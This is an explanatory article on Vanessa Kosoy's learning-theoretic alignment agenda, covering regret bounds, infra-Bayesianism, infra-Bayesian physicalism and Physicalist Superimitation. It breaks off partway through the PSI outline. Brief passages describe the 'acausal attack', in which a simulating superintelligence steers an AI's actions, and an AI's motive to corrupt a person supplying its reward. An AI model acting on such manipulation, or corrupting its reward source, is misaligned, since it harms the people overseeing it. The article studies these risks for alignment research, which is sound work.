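# Vanessa Kosoy's 2023 Status Report on the Learning-Theoretic Alignment Agenda

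## What the agenda is and how it stood in 2018

The learning-theoretic agenda (LTA) is a research programme in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. It aims to develop a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, then use that theory to design a powerful AI that its makers could prove to be aligned. Vanessa Kosoy set out the programme in 2018 and reviewed it in April 2023 in an online article, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*. The review covers the programme's main problems, its results and eighteen research directions, and ends with a proposal for an aligned AI called Physicalist Superimitation (PSI).

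Kosoy has a bachelor's degree in mathematics and spent years in the software industry, mostly working on computer vision. In December 2023, Kosoy told the interviewer Will Petillo that the way into the subject was coming across papers by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter on mathematical models of general intelligence by chance. Kosoy began the research in spare time and was later paid by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organisations to study existential risk from AI, and then by the Long-Term Future Fund, whose support made the work full-time. According to *Vanessa Kosoy*, a profile on the website of MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, Kosoy is now research lead at CORAL, the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, and a doctoral student at the Technion in Israel, and does the same research in both roles. In *Mathematical theory of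 bounded learning agents*, Kosoy sought money to hire a third researcher for the laboratory, whose team then consisted of Kosoy and Alex Appel.

Kosoy wrote the 2023 report for several reasons. Most of the programme's output was technical, and Kosoy kept having to explain its purpose in private conversations. Many readers also mistook one part of the programme, infra-Bayesianism, for the whole. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses are all somewhat wrong. Kosoy also wanted to recruit researchers. The alignment researcher Nate Soares had recently argued that people in the field do not "stack", meaning that extra people barely speed up an existing line of work because talented newcomers tend to start their own. Kosoy thought this was plainly false of the LTA, which had plenty of well-defined problems that different people could work on at the same time. ALTER,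 an Israeli organisation, had announced a prize for work on these problems.

### Agents, regret and AIXI

Kosoy uses "agent" to mean any system, including a human, that has goals, learns a model of the world around it and uses the model to make long-term plans. An agent's policy is the rule that gives its action for every history of actions and observations, and its prior is the set of weights it gives its hypotheses before seeing any evidence. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies such agents, which act in an initially unknown environment and try to collect as much reward as possible over time. The reward can be any precisely specified function of what happens, not just a signal from outside.

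Regret is the usual measure of how well such an agent learns. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines it as the gap between the expected utility of the best policy for an environment and the expected utility the agent gets there. A regret bound is a proved limit on that gap, and it has to hold in every environment the agent might face. If the limit grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average loss per step shrinks toward zero, and we can fairly say the agent learns its environment.

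Suppose one slot machine always pays 1 and another always pays 0. An agent that tries each once and then stays with the better one has an excellent regret bound, because it loses at most one point whether it plays a hundred rounds or a million.

Now suppose the agent faces two buttons, A and B, instead of the machines. One leads permanently to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, and the other leads permanently to a state that gives 0. A is the good button in the first possible world, and B is the good button in the second. The agent cannot tell which world it is in without pressing one. If it presses A with probability p and B otherwise, and then lives for T steps, its expected regret is (1 − p)T in the first world and pT in the second. These add up to T for any p, so the expected regret is at least T/2 in at least one of the worlds. No agent can therefore have a good regret bound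 on both worlds, because the loss grows in proportion to the lifetime and the agent can only learn which world it is in by making an irreversible choice.

A trap is an action whose long-term loss cannot be undone. Whether an action counts as a trap depends on whether the uncertainty is about which world the agent is in or comes from chance within a single world. Suppose the agent thinks two worlds are equally likely, and a different button is good in each. Pressing the wrong button is a trap, because the best policy for that world would have pressed the other one. If there is instead a single world in which a fair coin determines which button is good, even the best possible policy wins only half the time. The agent loses nothing compared with that policy, so there is no trap, although its chance of winning is the same in both cases.

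Reinforcement learning researchers have mostly avoided the problem of traps. According to Kosoy, some assume the environment has none. Others divide time into episodes, and either reset the environment after each one or take the damage from earlier episodes as given when they score the current one. With that scoring, an agent can ruin itself early and still have low regret. Algorithms that explore at random eventually fall into every trap they encounter, which is acceptable in a simulator but not in surgery or aboard a spacecraft.

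The buttons matter so much to Kosoy because they spoil the guarantees of AIXI, the programme's starting point. AIXI is a model of an ideal agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that could be generating its observations and rewards in response to its actions. A program n bits long gets a weight proportional to 2 to the power −n, so each extra bit halves the weight, and a program drops out once its output conflicts with what the agent has seen. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected total reward under the remaining weights. The weighting comes from Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter replaced the true probabilities, which no real agent knows, with a generalized form of this weighting.

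In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter called the result apparently the first sound and complete theory of a universally optimal rational agent. One sense of "optimal" was that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This property is weaker than it sounds. Jan Leike and Hutter later constructed a "dogmatic prior", an example repeated in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025). Under this prior, the agent starts out nearly certain that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring it zero reward forever, so it may never depart from that policy and never learn that its belief is false. AIXI is also uncomputable, so nobody can run it, but it is still a standard reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, treats universal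 AI, the theory built around AIXI, as the endpoint of the continuum of machine intelligence.

### The 2018 agenda

In 2018 Kosoy took AIXI as a rough first model of intelligence and listed its problems. The first was that no agent has a useful regret bound over all computable environments, because some contain traps. AIXI also doesn't account for the possibility that the environment could alter the agent's program, as anyone with access to a robot's computer could. It considers only computable hypotheses but is itself uncomputable, so it has no guarantees in a world that contains a second AIXI. Finally, it seemed likely to fail in puzzles where someone predicts the agent's choice in advance and acts on the prediction. Kosoy expected solutions to the other problems to more or less resolve this last one.

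Kosoy held that a solution to alignment must rest on rigorous mathematics, with every mathematical assumption either proved or as well supported as the leading conjectures of complexity theory. Humanity may get only one attempt and so may have little experience to draw on, and without a theory nobody can say how far results from weak systems carry over to strong ones. She accepted that some quantities that depend on humans or physics would have to be estimated, with cautious margins. She also allowed heuristics, provided that their failure would make the AI weak rather than misaligned.

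The agenda's method was to state the guarantee that an intelligent or aligned agent should satisfy, usually a regret bound, before looking for an algorithm. The algorithm served mainly to prove that the guarantee was achievable, and Kosoy was willing to discard it afterwards. Computational limits were likewise introduced in stages, starting with what an agent could learn with unlimited computation, then what it could learn if computing time may grow exponentially with the length of the correct hypothesis, and leaving efficient algorithms for last. Alignment fits this approach because a regret bound is a guarantee about behaviour. If the reward measures what people want, and the agent provably earns nearly as much of it as possible even when it cannot see the reward directly, the bound is to that extent a proof of alignment.

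The agenda assumes that intelligence has a mathematical theory. Not everything does, and nobody expects a tractable mathematics of Rococo architecture or a simple equation for the coastline of Africa. Kosoy conjectured that intelligence is different because it is a natural concept, and that natural concepts have useful mathematical theories. Intelligence here means the ability to make choices that promote one's goals in an environment one does not fully know. Values were supposed to be natural in the same way, though they might be imprecise at the edges. The sun's centre of mass is also imprecise, because no rule settles which particles belong to the sun, but astronomers can still use the concept. Kosoy was less sure that a powerful AI could itself run on a simple algorithm, though it seemed to count in favour that humans evolved for one narrow way of life and can nonetheless solve very different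 kinds of problems.

The work fell into four parts. The largest, universal reinforcement learning, was the search for guarantees general and strong enough to serve as a definition of intelligence. It required incomplete models, hypotheses that describe only part of the environment, so that an agent could cope with a world more complex than itself. It also required some account of traps, and Kosoy wondered how humanity as a whole had avoided them. One speculative answer was that a small group of people has rarely been able to cause disaster for everyone, so each human life works somewhat like an episode in reinforcement learning. Kosoy also wanted regret bounds that exploit the layered structure of the world, which lets physicists study a pendulum without string theory.

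The second part of the agenda covered value learning protocols. An AI might receive human values in a formal language or as a reward signal, learn them from ordinary speech, infer them from behaviour, or extract them from a complete description of a person's brain. Kosoy saw problems with each. A reward signal produced by a person becomes unreliable if something corrupts that person, and it can give the AI a motive to corrupt them. Behaviour reveals only preferences that a person is able to act on. Somebody who turns down a $100 chess match against Garry Kasparov may fear losing, dislike chess, or not want the money, and an AI that could beat Kasparov could not infer the reason from the refusal. At the time, Kosoy favoured delegative reinforcement learning (DRL), in which the AI sometimes hands control to a human advisor to learn which actions are safe.

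Kosoy named the third part "taming daemons", after malign agents that might arise inside the AI's own reasoning. The fourth, recursive self-improvement, had low priority because the idea of an AI that rapidly makes itself more capable had little rigorous support. Kosoy proposed treating dangerous self-modifications as traps, and pointed out that on any given hardware, an AI can improve only up to the best possible implementation of its algorithm. It was an open question whether the AI would improve exponentially for a time as it approached that limit.

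### The five problems of the 2023 report

Five years later Kosoy still stood by most of the 2018 philosophy and chose not to repeat it. The list of problems had changed more. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* there are five, each a gap between AIXI and a satisfactory theory of agents:

1. Computational limits: AIXI is uncomputable, and the priors for which efficient learning algorithms exist exclude traps and are too poor to describe the real world.
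2. Frequentist guarantees: AIXI does well on average over its hypotheses, whereas a theory of learning should say when an agent comes to do well in the particular world it inhabits.
3. Value ontology: AIXI's goals concern only what it observes, but an agent can care about things it never sees, such as how many people suffer from malaria.
4. Cartesian privilege: AIXI judges the simplicity of a hypothesis by how briefly it describes the agent's own inputs and outputs, while physicists judge a theory by its account of particles and fields.
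5. Descriptive agent theory: AIXI shows what an ideal agent would do with a given goal, and leaves open how to recognise a real, imperfect agent and work out what its goal is.

The second heading now covers traps and worlds too complex for the agent's hypotheses. The prediction puzzles are no longer listed separately. Value ontology and descriptive agent theory are now part of the foundations; in 2018 Kosoy had treated imperfect rationality mainly as an aid to value learning. Kosoy deliberately leaves AIXI's reliance on expected utility off the list. Kosoy regards the theorems supporting expected utility as evidence but not proof, gives more weight to the large body of successful theory built on it, and would drop it only for a better alternative or if a concrete problem made that necessary.

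Kosoy first argues that such a list matters to people worried about dangerous AI because a mathematical theory shrinks the problem. A proof that a design is aligned holds only inside a model, but it replaces a long chain of fallible judgements with the single task of checking that the model's assumptions hold in the actual machine. Similarly, a secure cryptographic protocol doesn't protect a user whose password is a birthday, but it narrows down where to look for weak points. Theory also helps researchers extrapolate from experiments to new systems, and it gives even people who never do the calculations a useful vocabulary, as "heat" and "entropy" did for engine designers.

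People often ask Kosoy what a particular item on the agenda, such as value ontology, has to do with alignment. Sometimes there is a specific link, but Kosoy also has a general reply. An AI that does nothing is harmless, Kosoy told Petillo, but somebody else can still build a dangerous one, so people will need aligned systems strong enough to defend against it. Kosoy argues that if nobody understands some basic feature of intelligent agency, an AI without that feature is probably too weak to protect humanity. An AI with the feature is probably misaligned, because its designers don't know why or how it has the feature, and alignment is a small target that they are likely to miss if they overlook a significant effect.

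## Infra-Bayesianism: learning when no hypothesis is exactly true

An ordinary regret bound covers only the environments among an agent's hypotheses, and the real world is almost never one of them, a problem learning theorists call nonrealizability. An agent that has to learn and plan in a reasonable time generally needs hypotheses simple enough to simulate, but the world is far more complex than the agent, so no exact description of it is that simple. Brittany Gelb adds in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) that, according to the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory, an agent can't even start by treating every environment as possible.

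The problem is harder when the environment contains other agents. If Alice predicts Bob by simulating him while he simulates her, her simulation never finishes. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein tried to avoid this with "reflective oracles", hypothetical devices that agents can consult about one another. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, many such oracles are possible, and the method needs every agent to use the same one, as if somebody had designed the agents together.

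A good regret bound guarantees nothing in environments outside the hypotheses. Suppose an agent sees a 0 or a 1 in every round and chooses between action A, which has no loss, and action B, which has a loss of 1. Under every hypothesis, the observations are tosses of a possibly biased coin. Consider a policy that takes action B as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and switches permanently to action A once the pattern breaks. A coin soon breaks the pattern, so the expected total loss is below 3 under every hypothesis. But if the real environment alternates forever, the agent loses 1 in every round.

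### Credal sets and the worst case

Kosoy's remedy builds on the 2018 agenda's incomplete models, which describe only part of the world. Kosoy had worked on these models since 2017, and then developed infra-Bayesianism with Alex Appel, who writes online as Diffractor. The two presented it in 2020 in a series of articles starting with *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*. Infra-Bayesianism draws on the theory of imprecise probability. Kosoy said in a 2022 interview on the AXRP podcast, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, that mostly decision theorists and economists had used that theory before.

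The basic object is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. Kosoy's master's thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), introduces it with the Ellsberg paradox. An urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a bet that pays $100 on red from this urn below the same bet on an urn with 50 balls of each colour, and the same is true of bets on black. No single probability can explain this, because the chances of red and black add up to 1, so the two bets should be worth $100 together. Suppose instead that a person thinks the chance of red could be anything from 40% to 60%, has no view about which values are likelier, and judges each bet by its worst case. Both bets are then worth $40. Uncertainty to which a person assigns no probabilities is called Knightian uncertainty.

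An infra-Bayesian agent applies the same rule to whole policies. Given a credal set C of environments and a utility function U, it picks the policy π that maximizes

min over μ in C of E[U | π, μ],

where μ is an environment and E is the expected value. Kosoy likes to picture an adversary called Murphy, who sees the policy and then chooses the worst environment that C allows. Murphy is only a way of doing the arithmetic, and the theory doesn't assume that anyone is out to get the agent.

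For example, suppose an agent watches a sequence of bits, one per round. The even-numbered bits are always 0, and the odd-numbered ones follow no rule the agent knows. In each round it can abstain and get 0, or bet on the next bit, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. The credal set contains every distribution over sequences whose even bits are all 0. A bet on 0 wins in every even round. In the odd rounds Murphy can make any predictable bet lose, and even a random bet has a worst-case expected value of at most 0, so the agent can do no better than abstain. Over T rounds, with T even, this guarantees the agent a total of T/2 without any assumptions about the odd bits.

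The agent takes the worst case only within each hypothesis. It weighs the hypotheses with a prior, as a Bayesian does, and can learn which of them hold. Suppose one hypothesis is that the even bits are all 0, and another is that the odd bits are all 0. The agent can start by betting on 0 in every round, then stop betting on even bits if it loses on one, and likewise for odd bits. If either hypothesis is true, it ends with at least T/2 − 1, so its regret is at most 1 however long the game lasts. If all the bits are 0, it wins all T rounds.

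Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that a Bayesian method, a version of Solomonoff's predictor, eventually predicts the even bits correctly, even if no computer could produce the full sequence. Their proof covers only bits that a computable rule determines exactly. In 2023, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* still listed as open the problems of extending the result to random patterns, such as even bits that are 0 four times out of five, and to agents that act as well as predict.

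### Updating and Newcomb's problem

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists a rule for updating on evidence as its first infra-Bayesian result. The obvious rule, which applies Bayes' theorem separately to each distribution in the credal set, can make an agent abandon its own plans. For example, an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws a ball, and the agent wins a prize of 1 if the ball is yellow. Otherwise the agent learns only that the ball is not yellow, and bets on red or black for the same prize.

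Before the agent learns whether the ball is yellow, the better plan is to bet on black, because black and yellow together always make up two thirds of the balls, while red and yellow might make up only one third. Once the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the worst case for black is that the urn has no black balls, while at least a third of the non-yellow balls must be red. The agent therefore switches to red, even though it had good reason to plan on black.

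Infra-Bayesian updating avoids this by recording what the agent stood to gain in the cases that did not happen. Kosoy and Appel generalize credal sets to infradistributions. Each element of an infradistribution combines a probability distribution μ, a scale λ and a constant b, and gives a payoff f the value λE[f] + b. When evidence rules out some possibilities, the agent removes them from μ and adds to b the utility it expected from them. In the urn example, b is the chance of yellow. An urn with fewer black balls has a larger b, so black is still worth two thirds in every case and the agent keeps to its plan. Kosoy acknowledges that this rule is equivalent to one the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler described in different mathematical language.

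Another result concerns Newcomb's problem, the best known of the prediction puzzles that AIXI seemed likely to fail. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1 million if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected the agent to take both. Kosoy and Appel express the puzzle as an infra-Bayesian law, a hypothesis that limits what the environment may do and leaves the rest to Murphy. In their original version, Murphy chooses the prediction, but the agent gets an infinite reward if the prediction is wrong, so Murphy always predicts correctly. The worst case is then $1 million for taking only the opaque box and $1,000 for taking both, so the agent takes only the opaque box.

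This can look rigged, since anyone could get the same answer by crossing out the wrong predictions by hand. Kosoy replies that a later version of the theory doesn't need the infinite reward, and that such puzzles matter for a reason the objection leaves out. The usual decision theories assume the agent already knows how its world works, but a real agent has to learn it. An ordinary reinforcement learner that plays Newcomb-like games repeatedly will fail to reach the best reward in some of them, while an infra-Bayesian agent provably reaches it in a broad class of such games.

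That class leaves out games whose outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation that has no chance of arising. This can happen if both boxes are transparent and the predictor never errs. Kosoy leans toward thinking that we shouldn't expect agents to succeed in these games, because learning requires an agent to discard any hypothesis that rules out what it has observed.

In 2018, Kosoy hoped that such puzzles would largely resolve themselves, and by 2023 this had partly happened. Infra-Bayesianism, which was designed for nonrealizability, also handled most Newcomb-like problems, and Kosoy saw no way to get the same result from any rival approach. But handling them required a new kind of hypothesis, and it was still debatable which puzzles test an agent fairly.

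### The guarantees as of 2023

By 2023 infra-Bayesianism had a lot of mathematical machinery but few theorems showing that its agents could do something AIXI could not, which was unsurprising given that about two people had worked on it for a few years. The guarantees for agents in general environments were weak. One of the broadest showed that an agent could eventually learn hypotheses with finitely many states, provided it could always get from any state to any other, but gave no useful estimate of how long that would take. Infra-Bayesianism also left traps and the question of how much computation agents need to other parts of the programme.

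Low regret also permits some strange behaviour. Suppose an agent has learned that touching a hot stove lowers its reward by 1, and that the weather lowers it by between 0 and 10 a day for reasons the agent doesn't understand. The most it can guarantee under this hypothesis is −10 a day. If the weather actually lowers the reward by 5 a day, the agent can touch the stove once a day, end up with −6, and still have no regret.

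A hypothesis that limits the loss from the weather to 5 would rule this out, but the agent must already have that hypothesis. It is also hard to formulate a general version, such as one that limits the average loss from everything unexplained. A rule about any fixed number of days can fail in a world where the good and bad spells keep getting longer, and an agent can't test a rule about its entire life until most of that life is over.

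Kosoy agreed that a regret bound doesn't rule out touching the stove. But a natural learning algorithm picks a hypothesis that fits the evidence and follows a good policy for it, so it would touch the stove only if doing so made sense under some plausible hypothesis. Kosoy also tried stricter standards that might forbid the behaviour outright, but those had difficulties too. With a rich enough prior, the agent may have to touch the stove occasionally, because it can never be sure that doing so has no hidden benefit.

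A broader objection is that the first dangerous AI may be a jumble of heuristics, so unlike an ideal agent that theorems about ideal agents would be of little help. One possible answer is to build powerful AI on principles that its designers understand. Another is that deep learning may approximate the ideal. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes it as plausible that systems such as transformers, the networks behind today's language models, already learn with the kind of simplicity prior that the programme aims to find.

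### Regret bounds in 2024 and 2025

Later work has supplied some of the missing theorems. Kosoy's thesis deals with bandits, problems in which an agent repeatedly picks one of a set of options, or "arms". Each arm has a fixed but unknown credal set of outcomes, and in every round Murphy may pick any distribution from that set, taking into account the history so far. Regret is how far the agent's reward falls short of the best worst-case reward it could secure if it knew the credal sets.

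In one example, a city chooses its traffic light settings each day. The expected total number of trips from a residential district to the beach and the cinema is constant, but the split between the two varies with the weather, the films and the lights. Standard bandit theory assumes that each setting of the lights has stable average results. Adversarial bandit theory drops that assumption, but with infinitely many settings it requires the reward to depend on them in some regular way. Neither condition holds here, but the thesis proves that regret over N days still grows only about as fast as √N.

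The algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the evidence and acts on the one with the highest worst-case reward. It repeats the same choice until the average outcome allows it to narrow the set. If the hypotheses are far enough apart, regret grows only with the logarithm of N. But the bound worsens with the square of the hypotheses' dimension, and the method requires credal sets defined by equations. Kosoy found that good bounds often don't exist in simple cases where each hypothesis is only an inequality, such as a lower limit on expected reward.

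*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) studies much more general classes of hypotheses. It adapts the decision-estimation coefficient from earlier work on ordinary hypotheses, which measures how much reward an agent must give up when its observations barely distinguish one hypothesis from another. If the coefficient falls fast enough as the agent's estimates improve, and good enough estimates are available, regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds T. If it falls too slowly, no algorithm can keep regret below T raised to any fixed power less than 1.

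For the bandits in the thesis, the new bound grows with the number of dimensions instead of its square. Appel and Kosoy also treat reinforcement learning in episodes, where an agent faces S states and A actions for H steps and then starts again. Here the hypotheses may include inequalities. Regret after T episodes is at most about H√(S³AT), whereas the best earlier bound grew with T to the power 2/3. Going by these rates, an agent now needs four times as many episodes to halve its average regret per episode, instead of eight times as many. The improvement holds once T is large, but the algorithm is not computationally efficient.

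The estimates come from a procedure that works like a prediction market. It was inspired partly by Garrabrant induction, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues' method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. In Appel and Kosoy's market, every hypothesis has a bettor who reliably makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market's forecasts conflict with it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can keep profiting forever, so the forecasts can't keep conflicting with a true hypothesis.

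One more bettor makes money when the forecast rewards are too high. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an arm's reward is at least 0.7, and the actual reward is 0.8. A forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the hypothesis but too high, and only the extra bettor would correct it.

These results are also relevant to the worry that worst-case reasoning makes an agent too timid. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret on all of them gets an average reward about as high as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees, or higher. The agent therefore benefits from a friendly environment if some hypothesis describes what makes it friendly. The agent with the stove has no such hypothesis, so it satisfies the new bounds as easily as the old ones.

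### The experiments of 2026

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) implemented the theory as a working program for small problems without lasting states. They first checked the program by giving the agent a single probability distribution as its belief. In four bandit problems, its results exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent, as the theory requires.

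In the next experiment, one arm gives a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the other with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change unpredictably every round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. In the worst case, it does better than Bayesian agents that are certain of one particular pair of probabilities. But Aryal and colleagues note that a Bayesian agent with a prior spread evenly over the permitted range would also choose the second arm, so the experiment shows how much a Bayesian agent depends on its prior.

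The Newcomb experiment used prizes of $1 and $10 and predictors of varying accuracy. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking one box is worth $10α on average and taking both is worth $(11 − 10α), so taking one box is better when α is above 0.55. The agent chose correctly both above and below 0.55. But the agent was given the prizes and the predictor's accuracy at the start and had nothing to learn, so the experiment doesn't test Kosoy's claim that infra-Bayesian agents can learn to play such games well.

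The most informative experiment gave the agent two arms that pay 1 with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, without telling it which is which. In a risky world, but not in a safe one, the better-paying arm also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000. The published figures fit runs of 100 pulls, with a 1% chance of that loss each time an agent pulls the better-paying arm in the risky world.

When 99% of the worlds were risky, a Bayesian agent whose prior put that share at 1% had a median regret of 609.6 and suffered a catastrophe in 65% of runs. The infra-Bayesian agent, which assigned no probabilities to the two kinds of world, had a median regret of 9.6, about as much as a single pull of the trapped arm adds, and suffered a catastrophe in 4% of runs. A Bayesian agent with the correct prior got the same results as the infra-Bayesian agent.

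When 99% of the worlds were safe, this caution gave the infra-Bayesian agent a median regret of 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. The arms differ by 0.4 per pull, so this amounts to choosing the worse arm 99 times out of 100. The agent treated safe and risky worlds as a single hypothesis and judged it by the risky case. Because it avoided the better arm, it hardly ever tested whether that arm was safe. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that their regret bounds still grow in proportion to time, unlike those that Kosoy and Appel proved for their algorithms.

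## From delegation to Physicalist Superimitation

In 2018, Kosoy's main plan for getting an AI to pursue what people want was delegative reinforcement learning (DRL). The AI acts alone when it knows an action is safe, and otherwise leaves the choice to its human advisor and watches. Kosoy assumed the advisor avoids traps and takes the best action with at least some small probability. An AI faced with the two buttons can then let the advisor press one. Kosoy had proved regret bounds for simple versions of DRL, with finitely or countably many hypotheses.

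An AI that only watches people may not learn enough to outdo them, so Kosoy also sketched a scheme called learning by teaching, in which an operator acts and an advisor makes suggestions. The AI can watch them both, take over from the advisor, or take over from the operator. Suppose the operator has to match up the points of two networks that are identical except for their labels, and often fails. The AI can't tell from the failures what the task is. But it can guess several possible tasks, suggest a solution to each, and see which suggestion the operator adopts. The operator can recognize the right suggestion because checking a solution is much easier than finding it. Once the AI knows the task, it can do it alone.

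### Delegation and the acausal attack

Delegation was also Kosoy's defence against the "acausal attack", a threat that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano had identified. An AI like AIXI considers hypotheses in which a superintelligence in another universe is simulating the AI's situation on Earth. Kosoy nicknamed this superintelligence Mu. The simulation matches Earth up to a crucial moment, then diverges. If the AI thinks it is probably in the simulation, it may act on what it expects Mu to do next. If the AI is actually on Earth, Mu has then influenced Earth without any physical contact.

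Under DRL, when the AI is unsure which of the two worlds it is in and the difference matters, it hands control to the advisor. The advisor acts as a person on Earth would, and the AI discards the simulation hypothesis. This works only if the AI initially gives Earth a reasonable probability. If Mu can make the simulation look overwhelmingly more likely, the attack may still succeed. Kosoy suggested a prior in which referring to the AI's own source code adds almost no complexity to a hypothesis, so specifying where the AI is in the real universe would take less information.

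The researcher Jessica Taylor objected that an advisor who acts sensibly alone may not do so while working with an AI that is changing the world around them. For example, the AI might be halfway through building a nuclear reactor when it hands control to an advisor who doesn't understand reactors. Kosoy agreed that this was a problem. Even if the AI imitated the advisor perfectly, the advisor wouldn't know its reasoning and so couldn't continue its work.

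Kosoy's solution was for the advisor to keep a diary of the reasoning behind each step. An AI that learns from the advisor would then keep one too. The advisor wouldn't build a reactor without reading an explanation of how it works, so neither would the AI. Taylor thought this amounted to requiring transparency. Kosoy didn't dispute that, but found it interesting that transparency followed from DRL without a separate technique. The idea still needed a formal analysis, and it seems to limit the AI to plans that a person could have explained.

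### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

In 2018, Kosoy closely linked the boundary between an agent and its environment to the problem of traps, since an agent can't recover from being destroyed or rewritten. By 2023, the acausal attack had led Kosoy to formulate Cartesian privilege as a separate problem. The laws of physics don't predict an agent's inputs unless we add "bridge rules" that translate particles and fields into, say, the pixels of a camera. These rules are very long, so the true account of the world starts with a low weight under AIXI's prior.

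On AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of someone throwing a towel over an AI's camera, which turns every pixel black. The AI might then consider the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever all its pixels are black. Physicists would dismiss this immediately, because picking out one camera in terms of particles takes an enormous amount of detail. But "all my pixels are black" is a very short description of the AI's input, so AIXI would consider the hypothesis only slightly less likely than ordinary physics.

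The agent might be able to learn the bridge rules, but *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (Kosoy and Appel, 2021) argues that practical algorithms may take far longer to do so than a Solomonoff predictor would in theory. For a Solomonoff predictor, a thousand extra bits of description lead to only a correspondingly limited number of extra mistakes. But the time an agent needs to guess a password by trial and error, for example, grows exponentially with the password's length.

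Their alternative, infra-Bayesian physicalism (IBP), uses hypotheses that describe the whole universe, with no special place for the agent. The agent knows its own source code and looks for places where the universe is running it. It expects to observe the inputs the code receives there. The agent can more or less ignore any hypothesis that describes a universe that doesn't run its code.

This requires an exact definition of "running", which *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Marcus Ogren, 2025) explains. The definition starts with every conceivable set of answers to the computations of interest, including wrong answers, and keeps the sets that are consistent with the history of the physical universe. If 7 × 9 is 63 in every remaining set, the universe has run that computation, perhaps because someone used a calculator or laid out 63 objects in a grid. If it is 63 in some and 42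 in others, nothing in the universe depends on the answer, so the universe hasn't run it. The same test applies to the vast computation that corresponds to a person's brain having a certain experience.

A procedure called the bridge transform takes a hypothesis about both physics and the outputs of computations, and determines which computations the universe runs. It needs the sets of probability distributions that infra-Bayesianism provides, because with a single distribution its result would be that nearly every program is always running.

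An IBP agent's goals are also about computations rather than its own inputs. The agent can therefore care about people it never observes, and two agents with completely different sensors can have the same goal.

### Measuring agency

With IBP, an AI can work out which computations the universe runs, but not which of them are agents or what those agents want. Shane Legg and Hutter had proposed scoring a policy by its average reward across all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones. But the score depends heavily on the programming language used to measure simplicity, and it fixes the goal in advance.

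Kosoy's Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure (ADAM) scores a policy against every possible pair of goal and prior. For each pair, it takes the length of the shortest program that does at least as well as the policy, then subtracts the number of bits needed to describe the goal and the prior. The policy's score is the highest result across all pairs.

For example, suppose a chess program is 10,000 bits long, no shorter program plays as well, and describing the goal of winning at chess and a suitable prior takes 1,000 bits. The program then scores at least 9,000. A rock scores about zero, because it does nothing and a very short program can do the same.

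Subtracting the length of the goal matters because we can say that any policy's goal is to do exactly what it does. Armstrong and Mindermann used goals like this to argue that we essentially cannot infer what an agent wants from its behaviour alone. Under ADAM, describing this goal for the chess program means describing the program itself, which takes about 10,000 bits, and subtracting them brings the result down to about zero.

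A computable policy can't score more than the length in bits of its shortest description, so Kosoy reads the score as the number of those bits that contribute to agency. But a commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* pointed out that some powerful agents have short descriptions. A program that searches for the best plan by brute force is simple, and a few symbols can specify an enormous computing budget for it. It would optimize very well but score low. Kosoy answered that ADAM in this form is a toy model, and that a realistic version would have to count computing time as well as length.

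A second objection refuted one of Kosoy's conjectures. Kosoy had proposed that if AIXI has the same policy for two utility functions, the functions must be locally equivalent, meaning roughly that they differ only in scale. A commenter asked about an AI that plays Go. Its winning strategy should stay the same if a strange position that never comes up in good play is worth −1.01 instead of −1.

Kosoy conceded that the conjecture was "obviously false" as stated. Two utility functions can assign completely different values to what follows an action the agent never takes, so its behaviour won't reveal which one it has. Kosoy suggested several repairs, such as comparing the functions only along the paths the agent follows. But that might not be enough for an AI that has to pursue the same goal better than the original agent, since such an AI will presumably take actions the original never would.

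### How PSI would work

Physicalist Superimitation (PSI), which is based mainly on ADAM and IBP, replaced DRL as Kosoy's worked example of an alignment proposal. About a year after publishing IBP, Kosoy called PSI, then named PreDCA, the most promising direction Kosoy knew of. Despite Kosoy's earlier doubts about learning from behaviour, PSI is a form of imitation, in which the AI works out what a person is trying to do and does it much better.

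This is more plausible because PSI uses the person's whole policy instead of a record of their behaviour. For the person who refused a match against Kasparov, the policy also determines what they would do if offered a match against a beginner, which would help show whether they dislike chess or just expect to lose. In 2018, Kosoy thought that extracting values from a complete description of a brain was useful mainly as a thought experiment. Under PSI, nobody has to supply the description, because the AI looks for the person's program in its hypotheses about the universe.

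In outline, PSI has four steps:

1. In each hypothesis about the universe, find all the agents. IBP identifies the computations that are running, and ADAM picks out the agents among them.
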